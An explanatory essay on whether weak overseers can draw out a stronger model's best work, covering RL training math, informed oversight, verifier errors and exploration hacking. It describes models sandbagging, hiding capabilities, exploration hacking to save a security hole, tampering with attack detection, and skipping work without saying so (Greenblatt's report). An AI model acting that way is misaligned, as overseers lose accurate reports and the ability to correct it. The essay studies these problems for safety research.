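# Whether weak overseers can draw out a stronger model's best work when they cannot recognize it

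## What does it mean for an overseer to miss a model's best work?

Developers train large language models partly on judgements of their work. An overseer, which may be a person, a team or another model, supplies examples of good output or scores the model's output, and training moves the model towards what the overseer supplied or scored highly. This depends on the overseer recognising good work, and AI safety researchers worry about what happens when it does not. They use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform as well as it would if it were trying to. The hard case is eliciting work that the overseer cannot distinguish from something worse.

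Suppose a team asks a model for a plan to find out why some training method fails, and the model could write any of three. Plan A would find the cause. Plan B would produce a respectable result but leave the main question open. Plan C rests on a mistake that anyone on the team would spot. The team can reject C, but A and B look equally good to them. If the model submits B, the team accepts it and cannot tell from it that A was available. The recognition gap is the difference in value between the best output a model can produce (here, A) and the best output its overseer can tell apart from worse ones (here, B).

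Experts are poor at ranking research plans. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. For natural language processing, the majority vote of five researchers who knew the topic was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. The sample is small, and each expert spent only about nine minutes on a pair, so the true figure for careful experts could be a good deal higher. Still, accuracy rose only to 60% when the study used just the best performer on each topic, chosen after the fact. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) says that researchers routinely form useful intuitions from earlier work, but it also describes such outcomes as very hard to predict.

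Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) went further in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having 43 researchers each carry out one idea, written by either a human expert or a language model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Before execution, reviewers rated the model's ideas 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. Afterwards, a new set of reviewers rated the model's ideas 4.1 and the human ideas 4.8 again. The human lead after execution is not statistically significant when each project counts once, but the larger drop in the model's scores is. The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can propose. The evidence that reviewers misjudge ideas before execution is less dated. Neither experiment showed a model withholding a plan like plan A, but they suggest that the team in the example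 is typical in being unable to rank the plans it reads.

### What training needs from the overseer

In supervised fine-tuning, the overseer collects prompts and, for each one, an output worth copying. The training program measures the probability the model assigns to each successive piece of text in an example. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the example more probable. After enough examples, the model writes similar things in response to similar prompts. The overseer never has to grade the model's own work, but it does need a source of good work to copy.

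In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. It produces several outputs for a prompt, and the overseer, or a program standing in for it, gives each output a score, called the reward. Training then makes the higher-scoring outputs more probable and the others less probable, and the process repeats with the slightly changed model. In the simplest version, expert iteration, the developer fine-tunes the model on only the highest-scoring output.

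If in one round the team gives plans A and B 7 points each and plan C 1 point, the average is 5. A method that weights each output by its distance from the average then pushes the model towards A and B with a strength of 2 each, and away from C with a strength of 4. The model learns to stop writing plans like C, but it learns nothing about the choice between A and B. If it never writes A, the team can't score A.

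Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes between on-policy data, which is sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data (also called demonstrations), which comes from any other source, such as people or other models. Developers have good reasons to rely on on-policy data. AlphaGo became better than any human at Go by learning from games it had generated itself, and the long chains of reasoning that current models write are too expensive to get from people. But training on a model's own attempts depends on the model making good ones.

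### Performing, checking, or neither

Which training signals are available depends on what the overseer can do. The easiest case is a task the overseer can perform. A chess grandmaster overseeing a chess model can provide both demonstrations, by writing down good moves for it to imitate, and scores, by grading its moves. According to Redwood Research, imitation brings performance at least to the level of the demonstrations or the highest level the model can imitate, whichever is lower. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster after training, it probably could not have played that well before. If it plays exactly like a grandmaster, it may have been capable of better play that the demonstrations would not reveal. A model's best route to a result may also differ from a human's. A model that fails to break into a computer by copying human hackers might succeed by splitting up the problem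 in a way no human would.

Breaking into computers is also an example of a checkable task, one that an overseer can check without being able to perform it. A team with no idea how to get into a locked-down Linux machine can still see whether the model got in. The team can't demonstrate a break-in, but its scores are reliable because they depend on the outcome rather than on how clever the attempt looked. It is disputed whether a model could keep failing a checkable task on purpose while its developers train it to succeed. The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis, in which sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, holds that it mostly could not.

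The remaining case is work that the overseer can neither do nor check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith arranges types of research by how people evaluate them. At one end is research judged by whether some number goes up. In the middle is ordinary empirical science, where people argue over interpretations but can run another experiment. At the far end is what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, forecasts of the far future, or an overall strategy for making advanced AI safe. People evaluate this work by thinking and arguing about it, and no result ever shows who was right. An overseer can still score a strategy document, but the only training signal left is the overseer's impression of it.

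Which of these cases the research plan from the opening falls into depends on how much effort the team will put into evaluating it. The team can only form an impression of the plan on the day the model hands it in, but can check it after a hundred hours of work. If there were two plans, the team might run both, but it could not run a thousand. For some questions about AI safety, the decisive experiment would be to release a possibly dangerous system and watch what happens.

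Much of the literature discusses this problem in terms of crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People easily recognize a picture of a bus, for example, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The trouble comes from fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which the paper calls hard-to-supervise. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that this medium carried light waves, and physicists gave up the idea only after experiment and a new theory forced them to.

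An overseer's errors can be random noise or systematic bias, and the two affect training differently. The experts whom Wen and colleagues recruited agreed with their own group's majority 75.1% of the time, little more than the roughly 69% expected from five people flipping coins. Scores this noisy don't consistently push a model towards one plan over another. Reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues favoured the model's ideas by more than a point on effectiveness, but the advantage disappeared when the ideas were carried out. Training on such biased scores steadily pushes a model towards whatever appeals to the reviewers, and adding reviewers with the same taste does not help.

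*Alignment is not solved*, an essay by Jan Leike of Anthropic, concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. Leike is still optimistic, because he expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated alignment researcher, since the field is their own, and to turn much of that research into measurable quantities. The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because the experts who did no better than chance could also read and understand every idea they were given. The second is stronger. Leike suggests letting models try many things and filtering the findings, so that experts can check results, which they do well, instead of having to forecast them. This approach offers less when there is no experiment to run.

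### Three reasons for a mediocre plan

The team might receive plan B for several reasons. The most ordinary is that the model cannot produce plan A, in which case the remedy is a more capable model or more of the usual training.

The other two involve a model that deliberately underperforms, and Redwood Research distinguishes between them. A model may hide a latent capability by choosing to submit plan B when it could write plan A today. It may also fail to live up to its potential, in which case it cannot write plan A today because it has avoided learning how. For example, ten approaches to planning might seem plausible, with the model unable to tell which is best. If it always uses the same one, training never compares the ten, and neither the model nor its developers learn how capable it could have become. Exploration hacking means avoiding certain outputs during reinforcement learning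 so that training never reinforces them.

A model can later use an ability it has hidden, perhaps against the people who failed to find it, so hiding is the main concern when developers test for dangerous skills. An ability the model never acquired is no threat in itself, but the work it would have made possible is lost, mostly in jobs that need specialized skill, such as safety research.

The three explanations can look identical from the outside, and they are hard to tell apart even when nobody suspects the model of anything. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of the idea pairs that Wen and colleagues used for testing, and anyone who saw only that score would have concluded that it could not do the task. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs labelled with their outcomes, it was right on 77%. The same data raised the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so much of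 the gain must have depended on something GPT-4.1 had before the training. That still doesn't show whether the labels brought out an ability it already had or taught it a new one.

### When nobody is hiding anything

Carlsmith points out that overseers can fail to get a capable model's best work even when it has no hidden aims, for simple reasons such as too few examples of the desired work or too little effort spent on the task. He gives most attention to failures of evaluation. The model may find a way to cheat the test, or the evaluators may not know how to judge its work.

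In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy observed that training on human feedback rewards a proxy, what looks good to people, rather than solving the problem. Over a few rounds of training, errors that reviewers catch and mark down become rarer, while errors they miss remain. The remaining mistakes are therefore concentrated among the ones reviewers are least likely to notice, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. This happens even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Good work can suffer in the same way. If biased reviewers score a smooth, conventional plan above a good one that relies on an unfamiliar idea or is frank about its weak points, training will steer the model away from the good one.

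That argument rests on how training works, not on measurement, but some users report this pattern. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, wrote in April 2026 that models' ability to make their output seem good was improving faster than their ability to make it good, especially on tasks that are hard to check. When he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project, reproducing a published result and testing variations on it, the model often skipped substantial parts without saying so. When asked directly whether they had carried out the full instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they had not. Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped somewhat, but runs that cheated achieved less and looked better, so the reviewer's assessment could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress.

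Greenblatt suspects that this happened because developers had graded hard-to-check tasks badly during reinforcement learning and the models had learned to do what the grading rewarded. He does not think it was intentional sabotage. His evidence is mostly his own experience with two models, since replaced by newer ones, on tasks he chose for their difficulty. He put the chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, but thought something similar would very likely persist in work on which human experts often disagree.

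### Why it matters

Many plans for making advanced AI safe rely on AI systems to do much of the safety research. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting them do virtually all of it, along with the strategic decisions. If those systems consistently hand in less than their best work, the research falls behind the dangers it is meant to address, while the people relying on it see a steady flow of acceptable work. When developers ask one model to find the flaws in another's output, they can often confirm the flaws it reports, but they don't know which ones it left out. If they then use its verdicts as rewards, those omissions affect the next model's training. In capability evaluations, where developers test whether a model could, say, plan a cyberattack, underperformance makes a dangerous model look harmless, and developers may release it with lighter safeguards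 than they would have chosen had they seen what it can do.

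## Does rewarding only what can be verified limit what the model shows?

Under idealized training, rewarding only what can be verified does limit what the model shows. Let U(y) be the true quality of an output y, such as a research plan, and let B(y) be the score the overseer gives it. This notation comes from *Informed oversight*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. The team from the opening example wants plans with high U but can reward only B. The model's best plan and its adequate plan differ in U but have the same B, so whether the model shows its best plan depends on how training treats two outputs with the same score.

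### What training aims for

A developer who trained a model only for a high score would, in the ideal case, end up with a model that writes its top-scoring output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the scores were perfect and the model had tried every possible output. In practice, models trained this way write less varied and less fluent text. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximizes

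average score − b × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the starting one. It is the average, over the outputs the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. D is zero if nothing has changed. The number b sets how strongly D is penalized relative to the scores, so a larger b keeps the model closer to its starting point.

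This problem has an exact solution. Write p0(y) for the probability that the starting model produces y, and p(y) for the probability after training. The probabilities must sum to one, and at the maximum no small shift of probability from one output to another can improve the total. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works through the calculus, which gives this condition for every output:

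B(y) − b · (log(p(y)/p0(y)) + 1) + constant = 0

Rearranging it gives p(y) proportional to p0(y) · exp(B(y)/b). Training multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its score, then rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the scores as the evidence. On that reading, an overseer who gives two outputs the same score provides no evidence for choosing between them.

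### Equal scores keep their starting odds

To compare two outputs, divide one probability by the other. The rescaling constant cancels, leaving

p(y1)/p(y2) = p0(y1)/p0(y2) × exp((B(y1) − B(y2))/b)

If the scores are equal, the last factor is exp(0) = 1, so training leaves the odds unchanged. Once the model reaches the optimum, further training makes no difference. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the same result from the penalty. Shifting probability among outputs with the same reward leaves the average reward unchanged but can increase the penalty, so the optimum preserves the starting proportions within each reward level.

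Suppose the starting model writes three kinds of plan. Most are adequate, and one in a thousand is the best it can do. The rest are persuasive but have a flaw that the team misses, so they score slightly higher than the others. With b = 0.05, the optimum looks like this:

| Plan | Share before training | Score | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive but flawed | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
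| Adequate | 0.699 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| Best | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.0003 |

The flawed plan's advantage of 0.1 multiplies its odds against each of the other plans by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. The best plan is still 699 times rarer than the adequate one, as it was before training, but both have become less common as the flawed plan has become more common. The best plan now turns up about once in 2,900 attempts instead of once in 1,000.

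If the three plans in the table have true qualities of 0.2, 0.6 and 1, in that order, the average true quality falls from 0.48 to 0.30 during training. The team sees only the average score, which rises from 0.73 to 0.78.

Fixing the team's mistake about the flawed plan would help only up to a point. This kind of training shifts probability between score levels but does not change the mix of plans within each level. At the 0.7 level, 699 of every 700 plans are adequate, so their average true quality is barely above 0.6. Whatever rewards the team attaches to its scores, it cannot raise the model's average above that figure, even though the model can write a plan worth 1. The ceiling is the highest average quality that the starting model's outputs reach at any single score level.

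### How large a difference the overseer must see

To make the best plan as likely as the adequate one, the team must score it higher by enough to offset starting odds of 699 to 1. The required margin is b times the natural logarithm of 699, which is 0.05 × 6.55, or about 0.33. If the scale stops at 1, a team that gives adequate plans 0.7 can score the best plan only 0.3 higher, which is too little.

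A smaller margin does little to make the best output common if it starts out rare. Suppose the team did notice something in the best plan and gave it 0.8, with the other two plans at 0.7. Its share would rise from 0.1% to about 0.7%. *SAGE* (2026) proves that if only a small fraction of the starting model's outputs earn any reward, the optimum can move at most (exp(R/b) − 1) times that fraction of the total probability, where R is the largest reward. In this case the limit is 0.64 percentage points.

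However, the required margin shrinks in proportion to b, and at b = 0.005 it is only 0.033. A team that could reliably see even a slight difference could make the best plan common by weakening the penalty. If the team sees no difference, no value of b helps. Weakening the penalty also magnifies every mistake in the scores, and the flawed plan in the table would be the first to benefit.

Repeating the training does not fix this. Some developers train for a while, make the resulting model the new reference point for the penalty, and train again. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k such rounds should lead to the same optimum as one round with a penalty of b/k. In the example, three rounds would raise the flawed plan to over 99% of outputs and reduce the best plan to about one in 120,000. The odds of the best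 plan against the adequate one would still be 1 to 699.

Removing the KL penalty altogether does not break the tie. If the best and adequate plans shared the top score, any mixture of them would be equally good by the team's measure. Developers sometimes add a bonus for randomness, called an entropy bonus, which *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes as a tie-breaker among actions of similar value. With that bonus in place of the KL penalty, any two texts with equal scores would end up equally likely. The best plan would still be a tiny fraction of the total, because an enormous number of different texts count as adequate.

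*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the penalized optimum gives some probability to every output that had some under the starting model. The team could therefore sample the best plan by asking often enough, but it would have no way of identifying that plan among the samples.

### Random error and systematic blindness

None of this requires the overseer to score accurately every time, because the formula depends on the average score of each output. If the team sometimes scores a plan too high and sometimes too low, but the errors average out to zero, the optimum does not change. Noise slows training because each score is weaker evidence about the average, but collecting more scores makes up for that.

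Suppose one plan's correct score is 0.1 higher than another's, and individual scores scatter around the correct values with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the team scores each plan once, it ranks them correctly about 64% of the time. If it averages a hundred independent scores for each plan, that rises to more than 99.9%.

Averaging more scores does not correct systematic errors. If the team's scores for the two plans are equal on average, it will pick the better plan half the time, whether it scores each plan once or a million times. If it scores the worse plan 0.1 higher on average, extra scores make it choose wrongly more often. It picks the worse plan 64% of the time when it scores each plan once, and almost always when it averages a hundred scores for each.

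Whether an error averages out also depends on how the developer uses the scores. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict human preferences, then use it to score outputs. One reviewer's careless judgement is noise, but a reward model that has learned from it may repeat the mistake on every similar output, and scoring the same output again would not correct it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a strong version of this point in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, the verifier, accepts or rejects each response. A verifier might run a program against some tests and accept code that fails on inputs the tests leave out. Their proof compares a case where every response the verifier accepts is correct with a case where some accepted responses are wrong. The starting model, the prompts, the verifier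 and all random choices are the same in both.

The first training step is identical in the two situations because it depends only on the verifier's decisions. Each later step starts from the same model and the same record, so training stays identical throughout. An alarm that uses only the training record therefore goes off equally often whether or not there are errors to find, and more data from the same verifier does not help. An adjustment to training that uses only this record, such as the KL penalty, also cannot guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. If the correct and the wrong accepted answers traded places, the record would be the same, but the adjustment would have to suppress the answers it had previously kept.

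The argument also applies to the research team. If different plans among those scoring 0.7 were truly the best, every number in the training log would be the same. But the theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible assignment of right and wrong, and Moya and colleagues note that it does not show that every monitor fails on every task. Someone who knows more about the task can rule out some of these assignments, and much of practical oversight consists of doing so.

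### Where real training departs from the formula

A real model computes the probabilities of all its outputs from the same weights, so an update that makes one plan more likely also changes the probabilities of many others, including plans that nobody has scored. Training can therefore change the relative probability of two outputs even if their scores are equal. The formula omits this effect because it treats each output's probability as separately adjustable.

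The drift can favour good work. Training on plans that the team can judge might teach the model something about planning that also improves the plans the team cannot judge. Researchers hope for this effect when they train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The drift can also favour bad work, as in an experiment by Moya and colleagues. They trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint.

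The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. On test prompts after training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct, even though correct answers and copied hints had started with equal shares of the mixture and always earned the same reward. Copying is presumably easier to learn than applying the rules. If so, a model that earns the same reward for an adequate plan as for the best one may learn to write adequate plans, since the best plan is likely to be harder to write.

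Drift can occur even without such a difference in difficulty. Moya and colleagues analyse one prompt with three possible responses, two accepted and one rejected, where the model has a separate adjustable number for each. If training follows the reward with no penalty, the accepted response that was already more common widens its lead over the other, because training pushes each response in proportion to its current probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the same tendency to maximizing average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing it.

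The share of accepted responses that are wrong at the start also matters. Moya and colleagues varied this share in a simpler simulated task. At 10%, both reward and correctness improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

A penalty limits how far such drift can go but does not control its direction. In the setting of Moya and colleagues, if the KL divergence is 0.02, the share of wrong accepted answers can differ from its starting value by at most 10 percentage points. A penalty also does not make a real model match the formula's optimum, which may be a distribution that the model's architecture cannot represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained eight very simple models that choose each symbol based only on the one before it. All eight came to produce almost nothing but valid sequences, but they concentrated on fewer and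 fewer of them and moved away from the target distribution in the process.

Departures from theory can also be benign. Researchers who tested resetting the reference point predicted that several rounds would match one round with a weaker penalty. The scores did roughly match, but true quality was significantly higher with resets. The researchers attribute this to the path training takes, not to its end point. The formula also assumes that every output with some starting probability gets its share of scores, but in a finite run the model may never write the rare ones.

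So after real training, the odds will be higher or lower than they were at the start. But as in the idealized case, the scores don't favor the best plan over the adequate one. If the best plan does become more likely relative to the adequate one, something else must be the cause, such as how the model generalizes.

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose bringing in new information. They audited some of the accepted answers to establish whether each was correct, and used the results to push the model away from the wrong ones. The digit model reached 97.2% correctness when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. This is encouraging for tasks where a full check is possible but takes a lot of resources. It is less encouraging for research plans, since a team can run only a few of them.

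### Why a stronger overseer can still fail

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that finding a cleverer overseer may not be enough. In a problem he named informed oversight, an overseer looks at an agent's action and has to set the reward so that the agent does its best at what the overseer cares about. One of his examples is an agent that is supposed to make original art. The overseer may be unable to tell from a painting whether it is original, because that depends on which other paintings influenced it.

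According to Arbital, the arrangement works when the overseer's score is an efficient estimate of true quality relative to the agent, which means, roughly, that the agent cannot predict which way the score is wrong. This refines the distinction between random and systematic error, because an error that looks random to the overseer is systematic to an agent that can predict it. The overseer must therefore know whatever the agent knows about the action being scored, though it can still be wrong about some things.

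An overseer's general intelligence does not guarantee that it can evaluate the agent's action, since the agent may have had thoughts while choosing that action that the overseer has not had. Arbital's first example is a Sudoku puzzle for which the overseer can find solutions by itself. The agent finds a solution but hands in only part of it. The overseer wants to reward partial answers that belong to some full solution, but most of the solutions it finds don't fit the part it was given. So even if the overseer is the better Sudoku player, it may not know whether the agent's answer is good.

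A second example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The overseer wants strings produced by applying the function to an input beginning with 111. The agent can easily make one by picking such an input and applying the function, but the overseer sees only the result and cannot tell it from any other string. In a third example, the overseer wants pictures of cats without hidden messages. If it cannot detect the messages, it has to score all cat pictures alike, so it either rewards pictures with messages or fails to reward clean ones.

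A comment under the Arbital entry distinguishes these cases by what the agent can prove. In the Sudoku case, and in the one with the inputs beginning with 111, the agent can prove that its answer is good by showing the full solution or the input, which is easy to reward. For the cat picture, there is no short proof that nothing is wrong, only a proof that something is, which the agent has no reason to offer. Realistic tasks involve arguments on both sides, and the hard part is getting the agent to volunteer the ones against its own work. The model's best research plan probably falls between the Sudoku and the cat picture. The model could point out a strength that the team had overlooked, but the team would also want to know about weaknesses it had overlooked in both that plan and its rival.

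### The cost of rewarding only what the overseer understands

Critics suggested to Christiano that the overseer could give a low score to anything it does not understand. He replied that such an overseer could never approve actions that work well for reasons that are hard to discover. If a model trained on historical data could predict that an action would have good consequences and the overseer could not, the system would perform worse than one trained without this restriction. Because every action whose benefits the overseer cannot foresee would get the same low score, however good it is, the agent would have no incentive to use what it understands on the overseer's behalf.

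Christiano has also illustrated the choice with an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can build the accelerator and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a wide range of things the AI could do for them.

Judging by results avoids that loss, but the agent can tamper with how the results are measured. Suppose a user wants an agent to protect a computer from attack and rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack. The agent can earn the reward by keeping attackers out or by undermining the mechanism that detects them. If it understands the system better than the user does, the apparent absence of an attack is weak evidence that it kept attackers out. Rewarding results is safest when the agent cannot interfere with how people measure them, as when a separate team runs a research experiment.

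Christiano's preferred solution is for the overseer to know everything relevant that the agent knows. He hoped to achieve this partly through amplification, which strengthens an overseer by giving it more time, copies of itself, tools or AI assistance, and partly by letting the overseer inspect the agent's reasoning. Arbital notes that inspection requires the overseer to understand something about how the agent's mind works, and that a method without this requirement would be more useful.

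### Paying for explanations

Christiano raised the possibility of having the agent inform the overseer by producing an explanation along with each action. The agent's reward would be the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is.

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders objects that the two parts of the reward can conflict. A good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's opinion of the action. The agent then earns more reward by choosing actions that are easy to explain but not especially good, or actions that look good as long as it withholds the explanation.

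The bonus is hard to set, as an invented example shows. Suppose a flawed action scores 0.8 unexplained and 0.3 once the overseer understands it. With a bonus of 0.2 for a full explanation, the agent gets 0.5 for explaining and 0.8 for staying silent, so it stays silent. If the bonus is 0.6, explaining gets 0.9, and the agent explains. But an honest, adequate action with little to explain might score 0.7 plus a bonus of 0.1, so the agent now does better by choosing flawed actions that give it a lot to disclose. The comment under the Arbital entry also warns that an agent rewarded for information will pick actions that are rich in information.

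Saunders suggests letting the overseer learn from the agent's explanations. The overseer scores each action before reading its explanation, using what it learned from earlier ones, and gives the bonus only for information it did not already have. An agent with a deceptive action then does best to perform it and explain it, earning both a high score and the bonus. The deception works only once, because the overseer will recognize it next time. Saunders treats each action as a separate episode, so the agent gains nothing by withholding an explanation to protect its future rewards.

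His concern is bad work that looks good, but the scheme would help with good work that looks ordinary. Suppose the model once submits its best plan and explains why it beats the usual approach, and the team learns from this and gives such plans 0.9 from then on. Their margin over adequate plans is now 0.2, and the next round of training cuts the odds against the best plan from 699 to 1 to about 13 to 1. This requires the model to write the plan in the first place, and its explanation has to apply to more than that one plan.

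Saunders names several difficulties himself. Each kind of explanation earns its bonus only once, so the agent gets little practice at explaining, which is a demanding skill. An agent may be able to carry out a deceptive strategy well before it can explain it, and until then the overseer cannot detect that anything is wrong. Some deceptive actions may have no explanation that generalizes. A further problem arises if the overseer cannot tell a true explanation from a plausible one, because the bonus then rewards plausibility and the overseer has the same trouble judging explanations that it had judging plans.

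### When the overseer notices only occasionally

Overseers can usually detect something, and even a small chance of noticing a difference can be very useful. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes finding a method that has any chance above zero of detecting forbidden actions, and making the penalty inversely proportional to that chance. If the overseer catches a forbidden action one time in a hundred, it makes the penalty a hundred times larger, so the agent expects to lose by taking any action it knows is forbidden. The post quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that punishments must be larger when they are less certain.

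The same arithmetic works for rewards. The best plan in the table needs an average margin of 0.33 over the adequate one. If the team recognizes a best plan only 1% of the time, it can supply that margin by giving a bonus of 33 each time it recognizes one. Such rare, large rewards would make training very noisy, and the model would have to write the plan hundreds of times before the average settled. False alarms are a more basic problem. If the team also mistakes an adequate plan for a best one 0.5% of the time, half the margin disappears. At 1%, the margin is zero whatever the size of the bonus.

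## Can a model withhold work that the overseer would recognize?

In principle, a model can withhold such work by hardly ever producing it during training. Suppose the research team from the opening example could always tell the best plan from an adequate one. The team would no longer give both plans the same score. But reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model writes, so the team cannot reward a plan it never receives.

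### How rare is too rare?

Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of producing a certain output on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that the output is missing from all of N attempts is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the output, 100,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of producing it at least once. With a one-in-ten-thousand chance per attempt, they almost always produce it.

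| Probability per attempt | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts | 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

If a model produces an output with probability p on each attempt, an overseer needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of seeing it, or 700,000 when p is one in a million. A program can check that many answers to a maths problem, but no team could read that many research plans.

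The probability also changes during training, and it can fall before anyone sees the output. In GRPO, the method from the digit experiment, a group of attempts that all get the same score teaches the model nothing. If the scores differ, the better attempts become more likely, and some of that probability can come from good outputs that the group happened not to include. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group changes the model while missing a rare kind of correct answer. If m is the probability of any correct answer and r the probability of the rare kind, the chance for a group of N attempts is

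(1 − r)^N − (m − r)^N − (1 − m)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare kind does not appear. The other two remove the groups in which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, since the model learns nothing from them. With m = 0.5 and r = 0.01, the result is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often leave the model unchanged and very large ones usually include the rare answer, so the damage is greatest at the sizes in between, which most developers use because their computing budgets are limited.

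Plyusov and colleagues saw the same pattern in real training. Using groups of eight attempts instead of two made a model more likely to solve competition maths problems in one attempt, but less likely to solve them at least once in 256. They recovered some of the loss by giving less weight to groups in which most attempts had already succeeded. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average rate of solving maths problems at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. The models in these experiments lost rare ways of succeeding even though they had no reason to hide anything.

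### When no attempt succeeds

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. The task was far too hard for the model, so every attempt failed an exact check and training had no successes to build on. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the same weakness on problems that a model almost never solves, even over many attempts, and adds that simply penalizing the wrong answers can make the model worse.

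Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this situation with a puzzle that a program can check perfectly. The model sees a list of the connections in a star-shaped network and has to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. In the hard version, ten branches of ten points each lead out from the centre. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with plain reinforcement learning and with three methods meant to help when successes are scarce. Two of these reward useful intermediate steps, and the third encourages varied attempts. The model never solved the hard version with any of the four methods, though all four worked on an easy version that it could already solve about 20% of the time.

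The step-by-step rewards failed for much the same reason as the final ones. These methods score a step by whether it makes later success more likely. They estimate this by completing the task from that point many times. If no completion succeeds, every step looks equally useless.

Mixing in puzzles of medium difficulty, with five branches of five points, in equal proportion did work. The model learned those first and then the hard ones, with no change to the training method. The choice of easier puzzles mattered, because when they had only two branches, the model learned to explore two and give up, and when the branches were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Prakash and Buvanesh used one small model on one kind of puzzle, but their result shows that zero reward under a perfect checker does not necessarily mean the model can't learn the task.

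A model that avoids success on purpose would produce the same flat line. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that found an unknown security hole in Linux while training on the system's code. Developers then train it to break into a Linux machine and reward it whenever it gets in. To save the hole for its own later use, the model can leave it out of every attempt, and training will do essentially nothing. Starting with easier machines might help here too, and Redwood Research thinks it could partly counter this behavior, known as exploration hacking. But the model could learn to break into all the easier machines and still never use the hole. Researchers who studied exploration hacking in 2026 concluded that it is a possible failure mode for sufficiently capable language models.

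### The case that training would win

Carlsmith (2023), in *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*, asked whether ordinary training could overcome this kind of resistance. The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if a model is capable of a task and its developers can check whether it has done the task, they can get it to do so with existing training techniques. This applies to models that are not wildly superhuman.

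Carlsmith's example, borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman, is a computer that the developers do not know how to hack. The only way to make a blue banana appear on its screen is to hack it. The model can do this but would rather do anything else. According to the hypothesis, training would probably still get the model to display the banana. Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis was true, and mainly wanted people to investigate it.

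He also stated a weaker version, which covers only tasks that the overseer can already perform. There are fewer of these tasks, and developers can show the model how to do them instead of waiting for it to succeed. The weaker version is enough for many tests of dangerous abilities. For example, people with AI assistants can already carry out many of the steps a model would need to copy itself and run without human help.

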